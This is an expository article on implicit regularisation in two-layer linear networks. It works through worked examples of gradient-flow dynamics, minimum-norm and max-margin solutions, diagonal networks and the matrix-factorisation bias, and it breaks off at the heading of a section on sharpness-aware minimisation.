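# Implicit regularisation in two-layer linear networks: how modified gradient updates act as penalties on activations, last-layer weights and outputs

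## Two-layer linear networks and what counts as regularisation

A linear neural network has no activation functions, the nonlinear steps that ordinary networks apply between layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and a product of matrices is also a matrix, so the network computes a linear function however many layers it has. Extra layers don't expand the set of functions it can represent, but they change how it trains, often in ways that resemble the training of ordinary deep networks and are simple enough to work out exactly.

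A network with many weights can usually fit its training data in infinitely many ways, and much of this work concerns how details of the training procedure determine which solution it reaches. Some changes to the procedure have the same effect as adding a penalty to the training objective. In a two-layer linear network, several such changes act as penalties on the activations, the last-layer weights or the outputs.

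### The model

The network takes an input x, a list of d numbers. Its first layer is a matrix W with h rows and d columns, which turns x into the hidden activation z = Wx, a list of h numbers. Its last layer is a vector v of length h, and the output is the single number

f(x) = v·z = v·(Wx).

Regrouping the product gives f(x) = β·x, where β = Wᵀv is the effective coefficient vector. Predictions depend on the weights only through β. Since β has d entries and the network has hd + h weights, many different weight settings give the same predictions.

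Suppose d = h = 2. Network A has the identity matrix for W, and v = (3, 4). Network B has (3, 4) as the first row of W, zeros in the second row, and v = (1, 0). Both have β = (3, 4), so they give the same output for every input. For x = (1, 0), that output is 3, but the activation z is (1, 0) in A and (3, 0) in B. The last-layer vector v has length 5 in A and length 1 in B. Infinitely many other such pairs exist, because multiplying W by any nonzero number and dividing v by the same number leaves β unchanged. A penalty on z or v can distinguish A from B, but a penalty on β cannot.

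### Training, and why anyone studies this network

Training needs a loss, which measures how badly the network does on an example. For a numerical target y, the usual choice is the squared loss, ½(y − f(x))². For classification with a label t of +1 or −1, the sign of f(x) is the prediction, and the usual loss is the logistic loss, ℓ = log(1 + exp(−t f(x))), which is small when f(x) has the right sign and is large in magnitude. Gradient descent repeatedly replaces the weights θ (all the entries of W and v) by θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the average loss over the training data and η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses the average loss over a small random batch at each step. Theorists often let η shrink to zero, which turns the steps into a smooth path called gradient flow.

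The smallest case shows how two layers change the training. With one input, one hidden unit and x = 1, the network is f = ab, and the squared loss for a target c is ½(c − ab)². Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this case along with larger ones. If a and b start equal, their product u = ab follows

du/dt = 2u(c − u),

and the solution is an S-shaped curve. Set c = 1 and start from u = 0.001. At time 1.7 the network has learned about 3% of the target, at time 3.5 about half, and at time 5.2 about 97%. A one-layer model with a single weight u follows du/dt = c − u instead. It moves fastest at the start and has covered about 82% of the distance by time 1.7. The two models can represent exactly the same functions, yet only the two-layer one has the long plateau and sudden improvement that people see when they train deep networks.

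That combination is the main reason researchers study these networks. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, survey the squared-loss case. They note that these networks can express no more than least-squares regression can, yet their loss is non-convex, with infinitely many global minima and saddle points but no other local minima. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare solvable models of this kind to the harmonic oscillator in physics, a simple system that gives intuition for harder ones. The analogy is limited because most exact solutions assume gradient flow, convenient data and a carefully chosen starting point. Saxe and colleagues did find similar learning curves in a network with tanh activations, but warned that the resemblance probably depends on the task. A result about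 linear networks is therefore best treated as a candidate mechanism that researchers still need to look for in nonlinear networks.

### Splitting the gradient in two

For the logistic loss, the chain rule separates each example's gradient into a part that depends on how wrong the output is and a part that depends on how the output responds to the weights. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why Is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, build their analysis on this split. Write σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) for the sigmoid function. Differentiating the loss with respect to the output gives −t σ(−t f(x)), so the direction in which gradient descent moves the weights is

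−∇ℓ = t · s · ∇f(x), with s = σ(−t f(x)).

The logit scale s is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class. It rises with the loss ℓ, since s = 1 − exp(−ℓ). Networks A and B both output 3 on x = (1, 0). If the label is +1, s is about 0.05. If the example is mislabelled as −1, s is about 0.95, and its gradient with respect to the weights is about twenty times as large.

The factor ∇f(x) is the Jacobian, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. It has one block for each layer. Changing the entry of W in row i and column j by a small amount changes the output by v_i x_j times that amount, so the block for W is the h by d matrix v xᵀ. The output is v·z, so the block for v is simply z. (Baek and colleagues print the dimensions of W the other way round, as d by h, but the product Wx needs h by d.) The squared entries of v xᵀ add up to ||x||² ||v||², and the length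 of the whole Jacobian is therefore

J = sqrt(||z||² + ||x||² ||v||²).

For x = (1, 0), J is √26, about 5.1, in network A, and √10, about 3.2, in network B. The two networks compute the same function and have the same loss, but A's gradient on this example is 1.6 times as long. In a one-layer model f(x) = w·x, the Jacobian is x whatever the weights are, so a training method that works by altering the Jacobian needs a second layer to have any effect.

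The squared loss splits in the same way, with the residual y − f(x) in place of t·s and the Jacobian unchanged.

### Explicit and implicit regularisation

Regularisation is, loosely, anything in the learning procedure that helps prevent overfitting, which happens when a model fits accidents of the training data and does worse on new data as a result. Explicit regularisation adds a penalty to the objective, so that training minimises L(θ) + μR(θ) instead of the loss L(θ), where R measures something undesirable and μ sets the penalty's strength. The most common choice is the L2 penalty, R(θ) = ½||θ||². Implicit regularisation, or implicit bias, is a preference among solutions that comes from the training procedure without such a penalty.

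*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) reported an early sign of implicit regularisation. It enlarged a network beyond the size needed to fit all its training data, without using a penalty, weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off units during training). The test error kept falling, even with five percent of the labels replaced by random ones, whereas textbook reasoning predicts that it should rise. The paper suggested that the optimisation itself favoured solutions with low complexity, "perhaps norm". Adding weight decay afterwards helped only slightly.

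In *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, Hernández-García and König (2018) argued that researchers used the terms "explicit" and "implicit" regularisation inconsistently, and proposed to define them by purpose. A technique is explicit if its designers meant it specifically and solely to limit the model's effective capacity, and implicit if the regularising effect is a by-product of the architecture, the data or the algorithm. Dropout is explicit on this definition but implicit on the definition by penalty, because nobody writes its penalty into the objective. The definition by penalty is more useful here because whether an update acts as a penalty is a mathematical question that doesn't depend on the designer's purpose.

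Weight decay is a borderline case. At every step, the procedure takes the gradient step and also multiplies all weights by 1 − λ, for some small λ. This is a change to the update, but most people think of it as a penalty on the squared length of the weights, which is correct for plain gradient descent.

### Three meanings of "reduces to a penalty"

Papers often state that some training method "is equivalent to" or "reduces to" a regulariser. The phrase covers claims of quite different strength.

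The strictest claim is that a method takes the same step as gradient descent on a penalised loss. The standard example is weight decay, whose update is (1 − λ)θ − η∇L(θ). One step of gradient descent on L(θ) + (μ/2)||θ||² gives θ − η∇L(θ) − ημθ, which is exactly the same when μ = λ/η. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, note that this is well known and show that it fails for the Adam optimiser. Adam rescales each weight's gradient according to the size of that weight's past gradients. It rescales the gradient of a penalty inside the loss in the same way, so weights with large gradients shrink less than they would under weight decay. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no choice of μ makes the two steps equal unless the rescaling is the same for every weight. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) points out that momentum, which mixes earlier gradients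 into the current step, also breaks the equivalence.

A weaker version of the same-step claim matters for two-layer networks. Suppose a method adds −c∇R(θ) to the descent direction, where c depends on the current example and weights. Each step then matches a step on L + cR with c held at its current value. But c can change between steps, and the whole run may not descend any fixed objective, because c∇R is in general the gradient of a function only if c depends on the weights through R alone.

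A different claim is that the method follows the same path to first order in the step size. Gradient descent does not stay on the gradient-flow path, since each finite step leaves it slightly. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculated the drift and found that the steps stay closer to the gradient flow of a modified loss,

L(θ) + (η/4)||∇L(θ)||².

One step of gradient descent differs from the original flow by order η² and from the modified flow by order η³. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) contains the same formula for gradient descent. The correspondence is approximate and requires a moderate step size. The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it leaves the global minima where they are and can only influence which of them the path reaches. An L2 penalty can move them. For a single weight with loss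 ½(θ − 1)², the modified loss still has its minimum at 1, but adding an L2 penalty of (μ/2)θ² moves the minimum to 1/(1 + μ), where the model no longer fits its one data point.

The third claim concerns only the final solution and implies nothing about the path training takes to reach it. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, hope that, among all weights with zero loss, training converges to those that minimise some function R. This holds for least squares in a one-layer model, where R is the squared distance from the starting point. They do not expect a simple R to exist in every case, least of all for nonlinear networks with many layers. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) instead compares the path of gradient descent with the path that L2-penalised solutions trace as the penalty weakens. The two paths differ but eventually point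 in the same direction.

These differences matter in practice when training stops early. Baek and colleagues note that when some training labels are wrong, test accuracy peaks in the middle of training and then falls as the network fits the errors. A sensible practitioner would stop before the network reaches its final solution, so we need a statement about the training steps rather than a theorem about that solution.

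The distinction also matters in experiments. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimate hidden penalties from measurements. One of their methods subtracts the loss gradient from the optimiser's update and fits the remainder with the gradient of a candidate penalty. Another assumes that the weights at a chosen point minimise the loss plus a penalty, and solves for the penalty. They count an estimate as successful if it matches a known penalty or if a model retrained with it arrives at the original weights. They acknowledge that arriving at the same weights does not show that the penalty was acting during the original training.

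The central result about two-layer linear networks concerns a single update step. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) computes the gradient at weights first moved a short distance in the direction that raises the loss. Baek and colleagues let that move affect only the Jacobian factor of each example's gradient. In a two-layer linear network, the resulting update is the ordinary SGD update plus one term that shrinks the hidden activation z and another that shrinks the last-layer weights v. The strength of both terms varies with the example and the current weights, so any conclusion about the whole training path or the final solution needs a separate argument.

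## What plain gradient descent selects in linear models

The ordinary SGD update in that result already steers training towards particular solutions, so to judge the effect of the two extra shrinkage terms, we need to know where training would end up without them. For linear models, theorists can often derive this solution exactly. It depends on the loss, the number of layers and, with two layers, the size of the initial weights. Below, τ denotes training time because t already denotes the label.

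### Least squares with one layer

If a one-layer model f(x) = β·x has fewer training examples than coefficients, infinitely many β fit the data. With the squared loss, the gradient on example i is −(y_i − β·x_i)x_i, a multiple of the input x_i, so every step adds a linear combination of the inputs to β. If training starts at β = 0, then β stays in the span of the inputs, the set of all such combinations.

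Suppose training converges to a β that fits every example, and let β′ be any other vector that does so. Both make the same predictions on the training data, so (β′ − β)·x_i = 0 for every i. The difference β′ − β is perpendicular to every input, and hence to β, which is a combination of inputs. By Pythagoras,

||β′||² = ||β||² + ||β′ − β||².

So β is shorter than every other interpolating solution. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues, 2017) gives this argument as a warm-up to a harder problem discussed below. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the residuals, so it covers SGD with any choice of batches. But it does require plain gradient steps. Coordinate descent, which changes one coefficient at a time, can reach a different solution.

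With a single training example x = (3, 4) and y = 5, gradient descent starting from zero keeps β a multiple of (3, 4), so fitting 3β₁ + 4β₂ = 5 gives β = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The alternatives (0, 1.25) and (1.67, 0) fit equally well but are longer. If training starts from (1, 0) instead, it adds a multiple of (3, 4) until the example fits, at (1.24, 0.32). This is the interpolating solution nearest to the start, because the part of the starting vector perpendicular to x never changes.

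### Early stopping and ridge regression

Training that stops before it fits the data gives something close to ridge regression, which is least squares with the penalty (μ/2)||β||². To compare them, split β into components along the principal directions of the inputs (the eigenvectors of the average of x_i x_iᵀ). Let γ be the average squared size of the inputs along one such direction, and b* the least-squares value of β's component there. Under gradient flow from zero, the component b follows db/dτ = γ(b* − b). At time τ it has reached the fraction

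1 − exp(−γτ)

of b*, whereas ridge regression shrinks the same component to the fraction

γ/(γ + μ).

With μ = 1/τ, early stopping and ridge keep similar fractions of the component. When γτ is 0.1, early stopping keeps 9.5% and ridge keeps 9.1%. At γτ = 1 the figures are 63% and 50%, and at γτ = 10 they are almost 100% and 91%. Early stopping always keeps more, by a factor of at most about 1.3. Both mostly remove directions in which the inputs vary little. For this reason, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, describe early stopping in linear regression as spectral regularisation.

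No single μ makes the match exact when the inputs vary by different amounts in different directions. If γ is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and training stops at τ = 1, ridge regression needs a μ of about 0.0005 to reproduce the shrinkage in the first direction and about 0.95 in the second. The early-stopping path is therefore a useful approximation to the ridge path, whereas weight decay and an L2 penalty are exactly equivalent at each step.

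### Logistic regression on separable data

In classification with the logistic loss, however, no finite β minimises the loss if some linear classifier gets every training label right, because scaling that classifier up always lowers the loss further. Under gradient descent, the length of β therefore grows without bound, and only its direction can converge.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found the direction. Let β̂ be the shortest vector with t_i β̂·x_i ≥ 1 for every training example. Its direction is the max-margin direction, the one that keeps the nearest training point as far from the decision boundary as possible. With a small enough constant step size and any starting point, gradient descent gives

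β(τ) = β̂ log τ + remainder,

where τ counts steps. For almost every dataset the remainder stays bounded, so the direction of β approaches that of β̂ at rate 1/log τ. (In degenerate cases the remainder can grow like log log τ.) The reason is that an example's pull on β shrinks exponentially as the model gets it right by a wider margin. Late in training, only the examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors, contribute noticeably to the gradient, and β grows as a combination of those.

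A small case can be solved by hand. Take two examples, x = (2, 0) and x = (0, 1), both with label +1, and replace the logistic loss by exp(−t f(x)), which it closely matches once the predictions are confident. Gradient flow on the summed loss from zero gives

β₁ = ½ log(1 + 4τ) and β₂ = log(1 + τ).

At the start, β points along (2, 1), because the longer input contributes more to the gradient. In the limit it points along (1, 2), which doubles the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, from 0.45 to 0.89. But β turns very slowly. The ratio β₂/β₁ starts at 0.5 and approaches 2. It is 1.29 at τ = 10, 1.67 at τ = 1,000 and only 1.82 at τ = 1,000,000, when the loss is about one millionth.

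Soudry and colleagues use this slowness to explain why further training can help after the training error reaches zero, even as validation loss rises. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) links the limit to performance on new data through standard bounds, which guarantee better generalisation for classifiers with larger margins. Nacson, Savarese and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that step sizes that grow as the gradient shrinks improve the rate to log τ/√τ for the exponential loss. Changing the optimiser can also change the limit, and Soudry and colleagues point out that adaptive methods such as Adam have a different bias.

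The limit is not especially desirable when some training labels are wrong. If the model has enough coefficients to separate the data with the errors included, β̂ has to satisfy the same constraint on a mislabelled example as on a correct one. Convergence is also so slow that β is still some way from the limit at any realistic stopping point.

### Two layers: a conserved difference and a change of speed

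Now return to the two-layer linear network f(x) = v·(Wx), with β = Wᵀv. Let g = −∇L(β) be the direction in which a one-layer model with the same β would move. By the chain rule, gradient flow on the two layers is

dW/dτ = v gᵀ and dv/dτ = W g.

Two facts follow in a line or so each. For the first, differentiate WWᵀ:

d(WWᵀ)/dτ = v(Wg)ᵀ + (Wg)vᵀ = v(dv/dτ)ᵀ + (dv/dτ)vᵀ = d(vvᵀ)/dτ.

So WWᵀ − vvᵀ stays constant throughout training. Taking the trace shows that ||W||² − ||v||² is also constant, where ||W||² is the sum of W's squared entries. This holds for any differentiable loss on the outputs, but only under gradient flow, since finite steps make the difference drift. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, use the same identity for each pair of neighbouring layers in a network of any depth.

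For the second, differentiate β = Wᵀv:

dβ/dτ = (||v||² I + WᵀW) g.

The second layer multiplies the one-layer update direction by ||v||² I + WᵀW, a matrix that depends on the current weights. Networks A and B above both have β = (3, 4). In A, where W is the identity and v = (3, 4), the matrix is 26 times the identity, so β moves in the same direction as in a one-layer model but 26 times as fast. In B, where W has (3, 4) as its only nonzero row and v = (1, 0), β moves 26 times as fast along its own direction but only at the one-layer speed at right angles to it, so B changes the length of β more easily than its direction. The same matrix gives the Jacobian norm, since J² = xᵀ(||v||² I + WᵀW)x.

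Plain gradient flow keeps the imbalance ||W||² − ||v||² at its initial value. This imbalance is −23 in A and +24 in B, so gradient flow can never turn A into B.

The simplest case is a balanced network, with WWᵀ = vvᵀ. Then W must have the form v uᵀ for some vector u of length 1, so all its rows are multiples of one another, and β = ||v||² u. The equation for β becomes

dβ/dτ = ||β|| (g + (u·g)u).

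A balanced network moves β twice as fast along its own direction as across it, and both speeds are proportional to the length of β. A small β therefore moves slowly, which causes the long plateau in Saxe and colleagues' S-shaped curve. For β = (3, 4), the squared weights of a balanced network add up to 10, compared with 27 in A and 26 in B. This is the smallest total possible for that β, which will matter for weight decay. Networks that start from very small weights stay nearly balanced because the conserved difference is tiny.

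### The minimum-norm solution survives the second layer

The equation dW/dτ = v gᵀ also determines which solution a two-layer network with one output selects in regression. With the squared loss, g is a combination of the training inputs, so every row of W changes only within their span. The part of W perpendicular to the inputs, W⊥, never changes and contributes W⊥ᵀv to β.

If training starts with W = 0 and v ≠ 0, that contribution is zero, and any interpolating solution that training reaches is the shortest one, as in the one-layer model. Gradient flow does reach one, because the conserved difference keeps ||v||² at or above its initial value, so β keeps moving while g is nonzero. If the first-layer weights start small and random instead, the result differs from the shortest solution by at most ||W⊥|| ||v||. On the single example x = (3, 4), y = 5, the two-layer network also ends at or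 near (0.6, 0.8), so the second layer changes the speed and path of training but has little effect on the solution. As in the one-layer case, this part of the argument also holds for finite steps and for SGD.

If the first-layer weights W start with a large component perpendicular to the inputs, that component remains in the final predictor, multiplied by the final value of v.

A nonlinear activation weakens the result. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks of one or two ReLU units, which output max(0, w·x), with only the first-layer weights trained. On random inputs of sufficiently high dimension, gradient descent ends close to, but not exactly at, the minimum-norm solution. When the inputs vary equally in all d directions, the distance is of order √(n/d) for n examples. Earlier work had shown that the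 match is exact for orthogonal inputs and that in the worst case no such rule exists, even for a single ReLU unit.

### Layer alignment in classification

With the logistic loss on separable data, W and v grow without limit, but the conserved difference K = WWᵀ − vvᵀ stays fixed at its initial value. The matrix vvᵀ has a single nonzero eigenvalue, ||v||², which goes to infinity. Since WWᵀ = vvᵀ + K, the largest singular value of W (a singular value measures how much a matrix stretches one of its principal directions) also goes to infinity, while all the others stay below a fixed bound. Relative to its size, W therefore approaches the balanced form v uᵀ, whatever the initial weights were.

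Ji and Telgarsky proved that in linear networks of any depth, each layer, after rescaling, approaches a rank-one matrix, and its output direction lines up with the direction to which the next layer responds. They also proved that for the logistic loss β approaches the max-margin direction, so depth does not change the limit that Soudry and colleagues found for one layer. The theorem requires starting weights with a nonzero gradient and a loss no higher than that of the zero predictor. Without the second condition, training may never bring the loss to zero. The support vectors must also span the input space, and gradient descent, unlike gradient flow, needs step sizes that shrink over time.

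In their simulation on synthetic data, a one-layer and a four-layer network converge to the same classifier. In a preliminary experiment, they also find a form of the alignment in AlexNet, a standard nonlinear image classifier. Nacson and colleagues extended the max-margin result for linear networks of any depth to a wide family of losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial, and showed that it fails for losses with heavier tails.

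With a single output and either loss, a two-layer linear network trained by plain gradient descent from small weights reaches roughly the same solution as a one-layer model. The two differ mostly during training.

### The order in which modes are learned

To see those differences in full, give the network several outputs, so that the last layer is a matrix as well. Saxe and colleagues assume whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The correlations between inputs and targets form a matrix, and its singular value decomposition splits it into modes. Each mode pairs one pattern of inputs with one pattern of outputs and has a strength c, its singular value. If the initial weights already line up with these modes, the modes do not interact. The amount u that the network has learned of each one follows du/dτ = 2u(c − u), the equation from the scalar case, whose solution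 is

u(τ) = c e^{2cτ} / (e^{2cτ} − 1 + c/u₀),

where u₀ is the starting value. The network has learned half of the mode at time (1/2c) ln(c/u₀ − 1). Strong modes therefore come first. With u₀ = 0.001, modes of strength 4, 1 and 0.25 reach the halfway point at times 1.0, 3.5 and 11.0. When the strongest is half learned, the network has less than 1% of the next one.

A one-layer model on the same whitened data shows no such order. Each mode follows du/dτ = c − u, so all of them reach half their final value at the same time, τ ≈ 0.7. With one layer, the order of learning depends only on how much the inputs vary in each direction, while adding a second layer makes it also depend on how strongly the inputs predict the targets.

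Saxe and colleagues' formula assumes that the initial weights are already aligned with the modes the network will learn, although their simulations from small random weights came close to the formula's predictions. Martin and colleagues remove that assumption in their October 2026 paper, where they solve a two-layer linear network that starts with one layer at zero and the other a random matrix with orthogonal columns, scaled so that its squared singular values are 2ε. As ε goes to zero, training splits into two phases.

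In the first phase, whose length does not depend on ε, the network's singular directions turn towards those of the data. This is called silent alignment because the outputs stay near zero and the loss stays at its initial value. The second phase takes time proportional to log(1/ε). At time s·log(1/ε), the network has fully learned every mode stronger than 1/(2s) and essentially nothing of the weaker ones, if it has enough hidden units to hold them all. With ε = 10⁻⁸, for instance, a mode of strength 2 should appear at around time 4.6 and one of strength 0.5 at around 18.4.

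In a network of modest size, the loss then falls in steps. Between steps, the weights stay near a saddle point, where the gradient almost vanishes, until the next mode grows large enough to affect the loss noticeably. When the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs all grow together, the steps merge into a smooth decline as the network learns the modes from strongest to weakest. Simulations with 500 inputs matched these predictions closely.

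Early stopping in this setting filters modes much more sharply than ridge regression does. Each mode is either learned or left out, so the stopping time effectively sets the rank of the learned matrix. Martin and colleagues note that this helps on new data only if the strong modes carry real signal, and their analysis does not model generalisation. They also warn that the loss is a poor guide to what the network has learned, because it does not visibly change during the alignment phase. Someone who adjusts the step size by watching the loss could disturb the alignment without noticing.

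The theory still relies heavily on whitened inputs. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, dropped that assumption for the one-output model f(x) = v·(Wx). Their inputs vary equally in all directions except one, in which they vary much more. From small weights, β first grows along the correlation between inputs and targets, and only later turns towards the true coefficients. In one simulation, the variance in the high-variance direction was 21 times that in the others, and the true coefficient vector had a component of 0.3 along it. The early direction was then about 64 degrees from the correct one. With whitened inputs the two directions are the same, so β does not turn.

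Martin and colleagues list the general case, with unwhitened inputs and many modes at once, as an open problem. They also expect the waiting time to be logarithmic only in two-layer networks. In deeper networks that start aligned, it grows as a power of 1/ε.

### Diagonal networks and the size of the initial weights

In the fully connected network with one output, small initial weights lead to the shortest solution. Restricting the connections changes which solution is selected. A diagonal linear network has one weight per feature in each layer, so β_i = u_i v_i. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) analyses the equivalent form β_i = p_i² − q_i², where u = p + q and v = p − q. Every p_i and q_i starts at the same value α, so β starts at zero.

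Gradient flow on the squared loss gives dp_i/dτ = 2g_i p_i and dq_i/dτ = −2g_i q_i. Each weight grows or shrinks in proportion to its own size. Let G_i be the total of g_i accumulated over training. Then p_i = α exp(2G_i) and q_i = α exp(−2G_i), so

β_i = 2α² sinh(4G_i), where sinh(a) = (eᵃ − e⁻ᵃ)/2.

As before, g is a combination of the training inputs, and so is G. If α is large, a small G is enough to fit the data. Since sinh is nearly linear for small arguments, β is also almost a combination of the inputs, and training ends near the solution with the least ℓ2 norm (ordinary length). If α is tiny, G has to become large, and sinh grows exponentially for large arguments. Modest differences between the entries of G then become very large ratios between the entries of β, so a few coefficients dominate. In the limit α → 0, training selects the solution with the least ℓ1 norm, the sum of the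 absolute values of the coefficients. Such solutions tend to be sparse, with most coefficients equal to zero.

In between, Woodworth and colleagues proved that if training fits the data, it ends at the interpolating solution that minimises

Q(β) = α² Σ φ(β_i/α²), with φ(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

This penalty is close to quadratic for coefficients much smaller than α² and close to an absolute value, up to a slowly varying factor, for much larger ones. It characterises the final solution exactly and is one of the few implicit regularisers with an explicit formula.

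On the example x = (3, 4), y = 5, the formula gives the following solutions.

| Initial weight α | β₁ | β₂ | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.600 | 0.800 | 1.400 |
| 1 | 0.596 | 0.803 | 1.399 |
| 0.1 | 0.319 | 1.011 | 1.330 |
| 0.01 | 0.112 | 1.166 | 1.278 |
| 0.001 | 0.037 | 1.222 | 1.259 |
| limit α → 0 | 0 | 1.250 | 1.250 |

The model, data, loss and algorithm are the same in every row.

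Researchers call the large-α end the lazy or kernel regime and the small-α end the rich regime. In the lazy regime, the weights change so little relative to their size that the Jacobian stays close to its initial value, so the network trains like a linear model with fixed features. In the rich regime, the Jacobian changes substantially during training. Similarly, in fully connected two-layer networks, the matrix ||v||² I + WᵀW stays roughly fixed in the lazy regime and adapts to the data in the rich regime.

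The better regime depends on the problem. Woodworth and colleagues consider regression in which only k of d coefficients are nonzero. To do well on new data, the ℓ1 solution needs a number of examples proportional to k log d, while the ℓ2 solution needs a number proportional to d. When only a few of many features are relevant, small initial weights, which favour the ℓ1 solution, can therefore let the model learn from too few examples for the ℓ2 solution to work. This reason to prefer an ℓ1 bias doesn't apply when the true coefficients are spread over all the features.

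How small does α have to be? Woodworth and colleagues' guarantee for reaching the ℓ1 solution required exponentially small α, and they suggested that experiments in the true rich limit might be infeasible. Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, give a sharper answer for data with a unique ℓ1 solution. The distance from that solution shrinks in proportion to

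(α²)^(1−r),

where r is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the data. They proved matching upper and lower bounds, so the exponent cannot be improved. To find r, consider the changes to β that leave every training prediction the same. For each, divide the net amount by which it shrinks the nonzero coefficients of the ℓ1 solution by the total amount by which it moves the zero ones. The largest such ratio is r. In the example, the change (4, −3) leaves 3β₁ + 4β₂ alone, takes 3 off the nonzero coefficient and moves the zero one by 4, so r = 3/4. The distance should then fall like √α. In the table, cutting α by a factor of 100, from 0.1 to 0.001, reduces the unwanted β₁ by a factor of almost 9, approaching the predicted 10.

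So exponentially small weights are not required in general, but the distance to the ℓ1 solution can shrink as a very small power of the initial scale. In Matt and Stöger's experiments with noisy data, r was very close to 1, and two-layer networks approached the ℓ1 solution slowly. With three or more layers, the distance shrinks in direct proportion to the scale of the initial products for any r, and the deeper networks did better in those experiments.

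These results assume that every feature starts with the same weights. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) allows the initial weights to point in almost any direction, in the limit where their size goes to zero. It proves that training then minimises a weighted ℓ1 norm, in which each feature has one penalty factor for a positive coefficient and another for a negative one. The factor reflects how long the feature's weights take to grow from almost nothing to a noticeable size. A feature enters the model when its weights reach that size before those of competing features.

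For two layers with β_i = u_i v_i, every coefficient has the same penalty per unit of magnitude, so the total penalty is the ordinary ℓ1 norm for almost every starting direction. In deeper networks the starting direction matters. Suppose a feature's three weights start in the proportions √2, √2 and 1. Zhao and colleagues' formula then gives a penalty per unit of π/4 for a positive coefficient and 3π/4 for a negative one. The negative penalty is larger because the product of the weights starts out positive, and the smallest weight must shrink to zero and change sign before the product can become negative. This threefold bias towards positive coefficients on that feature comes entirely from the random draw of the initial weights.

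### Matrix factorisation and the nuclear norm

With several outputs and no restriction to diagonal weights, the learned function is a matrix, the product of the two layers. Theorists often study it through matrix completion, where the model is trained on some entries of an unknown matrix and tested on the rest. The natural analogue of the ℓ1 norm for matrices is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Keeping it small tends to produce low-rank matrices, just as keeping the ℓ1 norm small tends to produce sparse vectors.

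Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient flow on a two-layer factorisation, starting from weights close to zero, reaches the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. As part of their evidence, they took 50 by 50 matrices of rank 2, made 300 random measurements of each, and trained a factorisation with no limit on its rank. The factorisation recovered the matrices well, although a general symmetric matrix of that size has 1,275 free entries, far too many for 300 measurements to determine. The solutions also had nuclear norms close to the minimum.

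They proved the conjecture when the measurement matrices commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter. Symmetric matrices that commute share a set of eigenvectors, and in those coordinates the problem becomes a diagonal network, so the ℓ1 result applies to the eigenvalues. When the matrices do not commute, training can move in directions that this argument excludes, and the proof fails.

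Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) raised the first serious doubts in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*. They showed that the proof for commuting measurements works for any number of layers, so depth should make no difference if that case is representative. But in their experiments on 100 by 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10, networks with three or four layers predicted the missing entries much better than two-layer networks when few entries were available. Networks of all depths came close to the minimum nuclear norm when there were plenty of entries, but with few entries they reached solutions with higher nuclear norm and lower effective rank, a smooth measure of how many singular values matter. Gunasekar and colleagues' experiments had mostly covered cases where minimising nuclear norm and minimising rank give the same matrix.

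*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, a 2020 paper, took the argument further with a 2 by 2 matrix whose top-left entry is missing. The two off-diagonal entries are known to be 1 and the bottom-right entry is known to be 0, so every matrix that fits has determinant −1. Gradient flow on the factorisation cannot change the sign of the determinant, so if it starts positive it stays positive. As the other entries approach their targets, the determinant can stay positive only if the missing entry grows without limit. Every norm of the matrix therefore goes to infinity as the loss goes to zero, even though setting the missing entry to 0 would fit the known entries exactly. Training cannot be minimising any norm in this case. The rank account does better, since the growing entry brings the matrix closer to rank one.

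*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) refutes the conjecture with a 4 by 4 matrix that has six known entries, two equal to 1 and four equal to 100. The solution with the smallest nuclear norm, 400, has rank 2. Gradient flow from infinitesimal weights instead converges to a rank-1 solution with a nuclear norm of 20,002.

The paper's explanation is greedy low-rank learning. Near zero, one direction grows faster than the others, so the product first behaves like a rank-one matrix and settles at a stationary point among such matrices. If that point fits the data, training ends there, regardless of its nuclear norm. If not, another direction grows and the rank increases by one. This resembles the mode-by-mode learning in Saxe and colleagues' networks, except that the directions need not be known in advance. Arora and colleagues' equations are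 consistent with this. In a network of N layers, each singular value grows at a rate proportional to its own size raised to the power 2 − 2/N, so larger ones grow faster, and the effect is stronger in deeper networks.

Zhao and colleagues note that the greedy account does not carry over to diagonal networks, where training can also return a coefficient to zero after it has grown. But the dispute does not affect two-layer networks with a single output. Such a network learns a matrix with one row, whose rank is at most one and whose nuclear norm equals its Euclidean norm, so the solution with the least nuclear norm is also the minimum-norm solution.

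## Sharpness-aware minimisation in a one-layer model

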